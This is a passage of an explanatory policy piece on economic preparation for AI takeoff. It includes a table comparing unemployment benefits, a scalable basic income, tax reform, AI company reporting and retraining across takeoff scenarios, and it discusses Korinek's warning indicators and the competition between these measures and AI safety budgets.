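| Measure | Without a takeoff | In a slow takeoff | After a fast takeoff that people control |
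|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits that arrive within days | Help in ordinary recessions | Support people through years of layoffs | Support people while the government arranges something larger |
| A small basic income that the government can raise | Reduces poverty slightly | Can grow as wages fall | Gives the government a way to pay everyone |
| A tax system that relies less on wages | Raises revenue from other sources | Replaces lost income tax | Can fund most public spending |
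| Compulsory reports from AI companies on automated research | Improve ordinary regulation | Show how fast progress is | May give the only early warning |
| A ten-year retraining programme | Helps workers change jobs | Helps some workers for a while | Mostly wasted |

The basic income shows why flexibility is valuable. A generous payment would be very expensive if no takeoff came, but a government with no payment system might need years to build one. A small payment costs much less and gets the system working, so the government could increase the amount quickly if a takeoff came.

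It also has to decide when to use that option. Korinek suggests watching advances in AI research, the performance of new products, how widely employers use AI, and financial markets, and he considers the automation of AI research a particularly important sign. Relying on employment figures alone would be dangerous, since a fast takeoff might not show up in them in time. The Darden School of Business reports that Korinek thinks a takeoff could take anywhere from a couple of days to years. If it took days, no parliament could pass a new law in time, so legislators would have to write into law beforehand what would trigger higher payments and who would pay for them.

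Korinek's scenarios differ mainly in when AGI arrives, and his economic measures, such as a basic income, would do little to keep it under control and would be useless if it caused human extinction. A government that adopted them all would still need to spend money on making AI safe, and Jones's estimates suggest that this could cost more than the retraining programme. The two budgets would compete for money, but company reports on how fast AI research is accelerating would help with both, since officials need that information to decide when to raise benefits and when to demand stronger safeguards.
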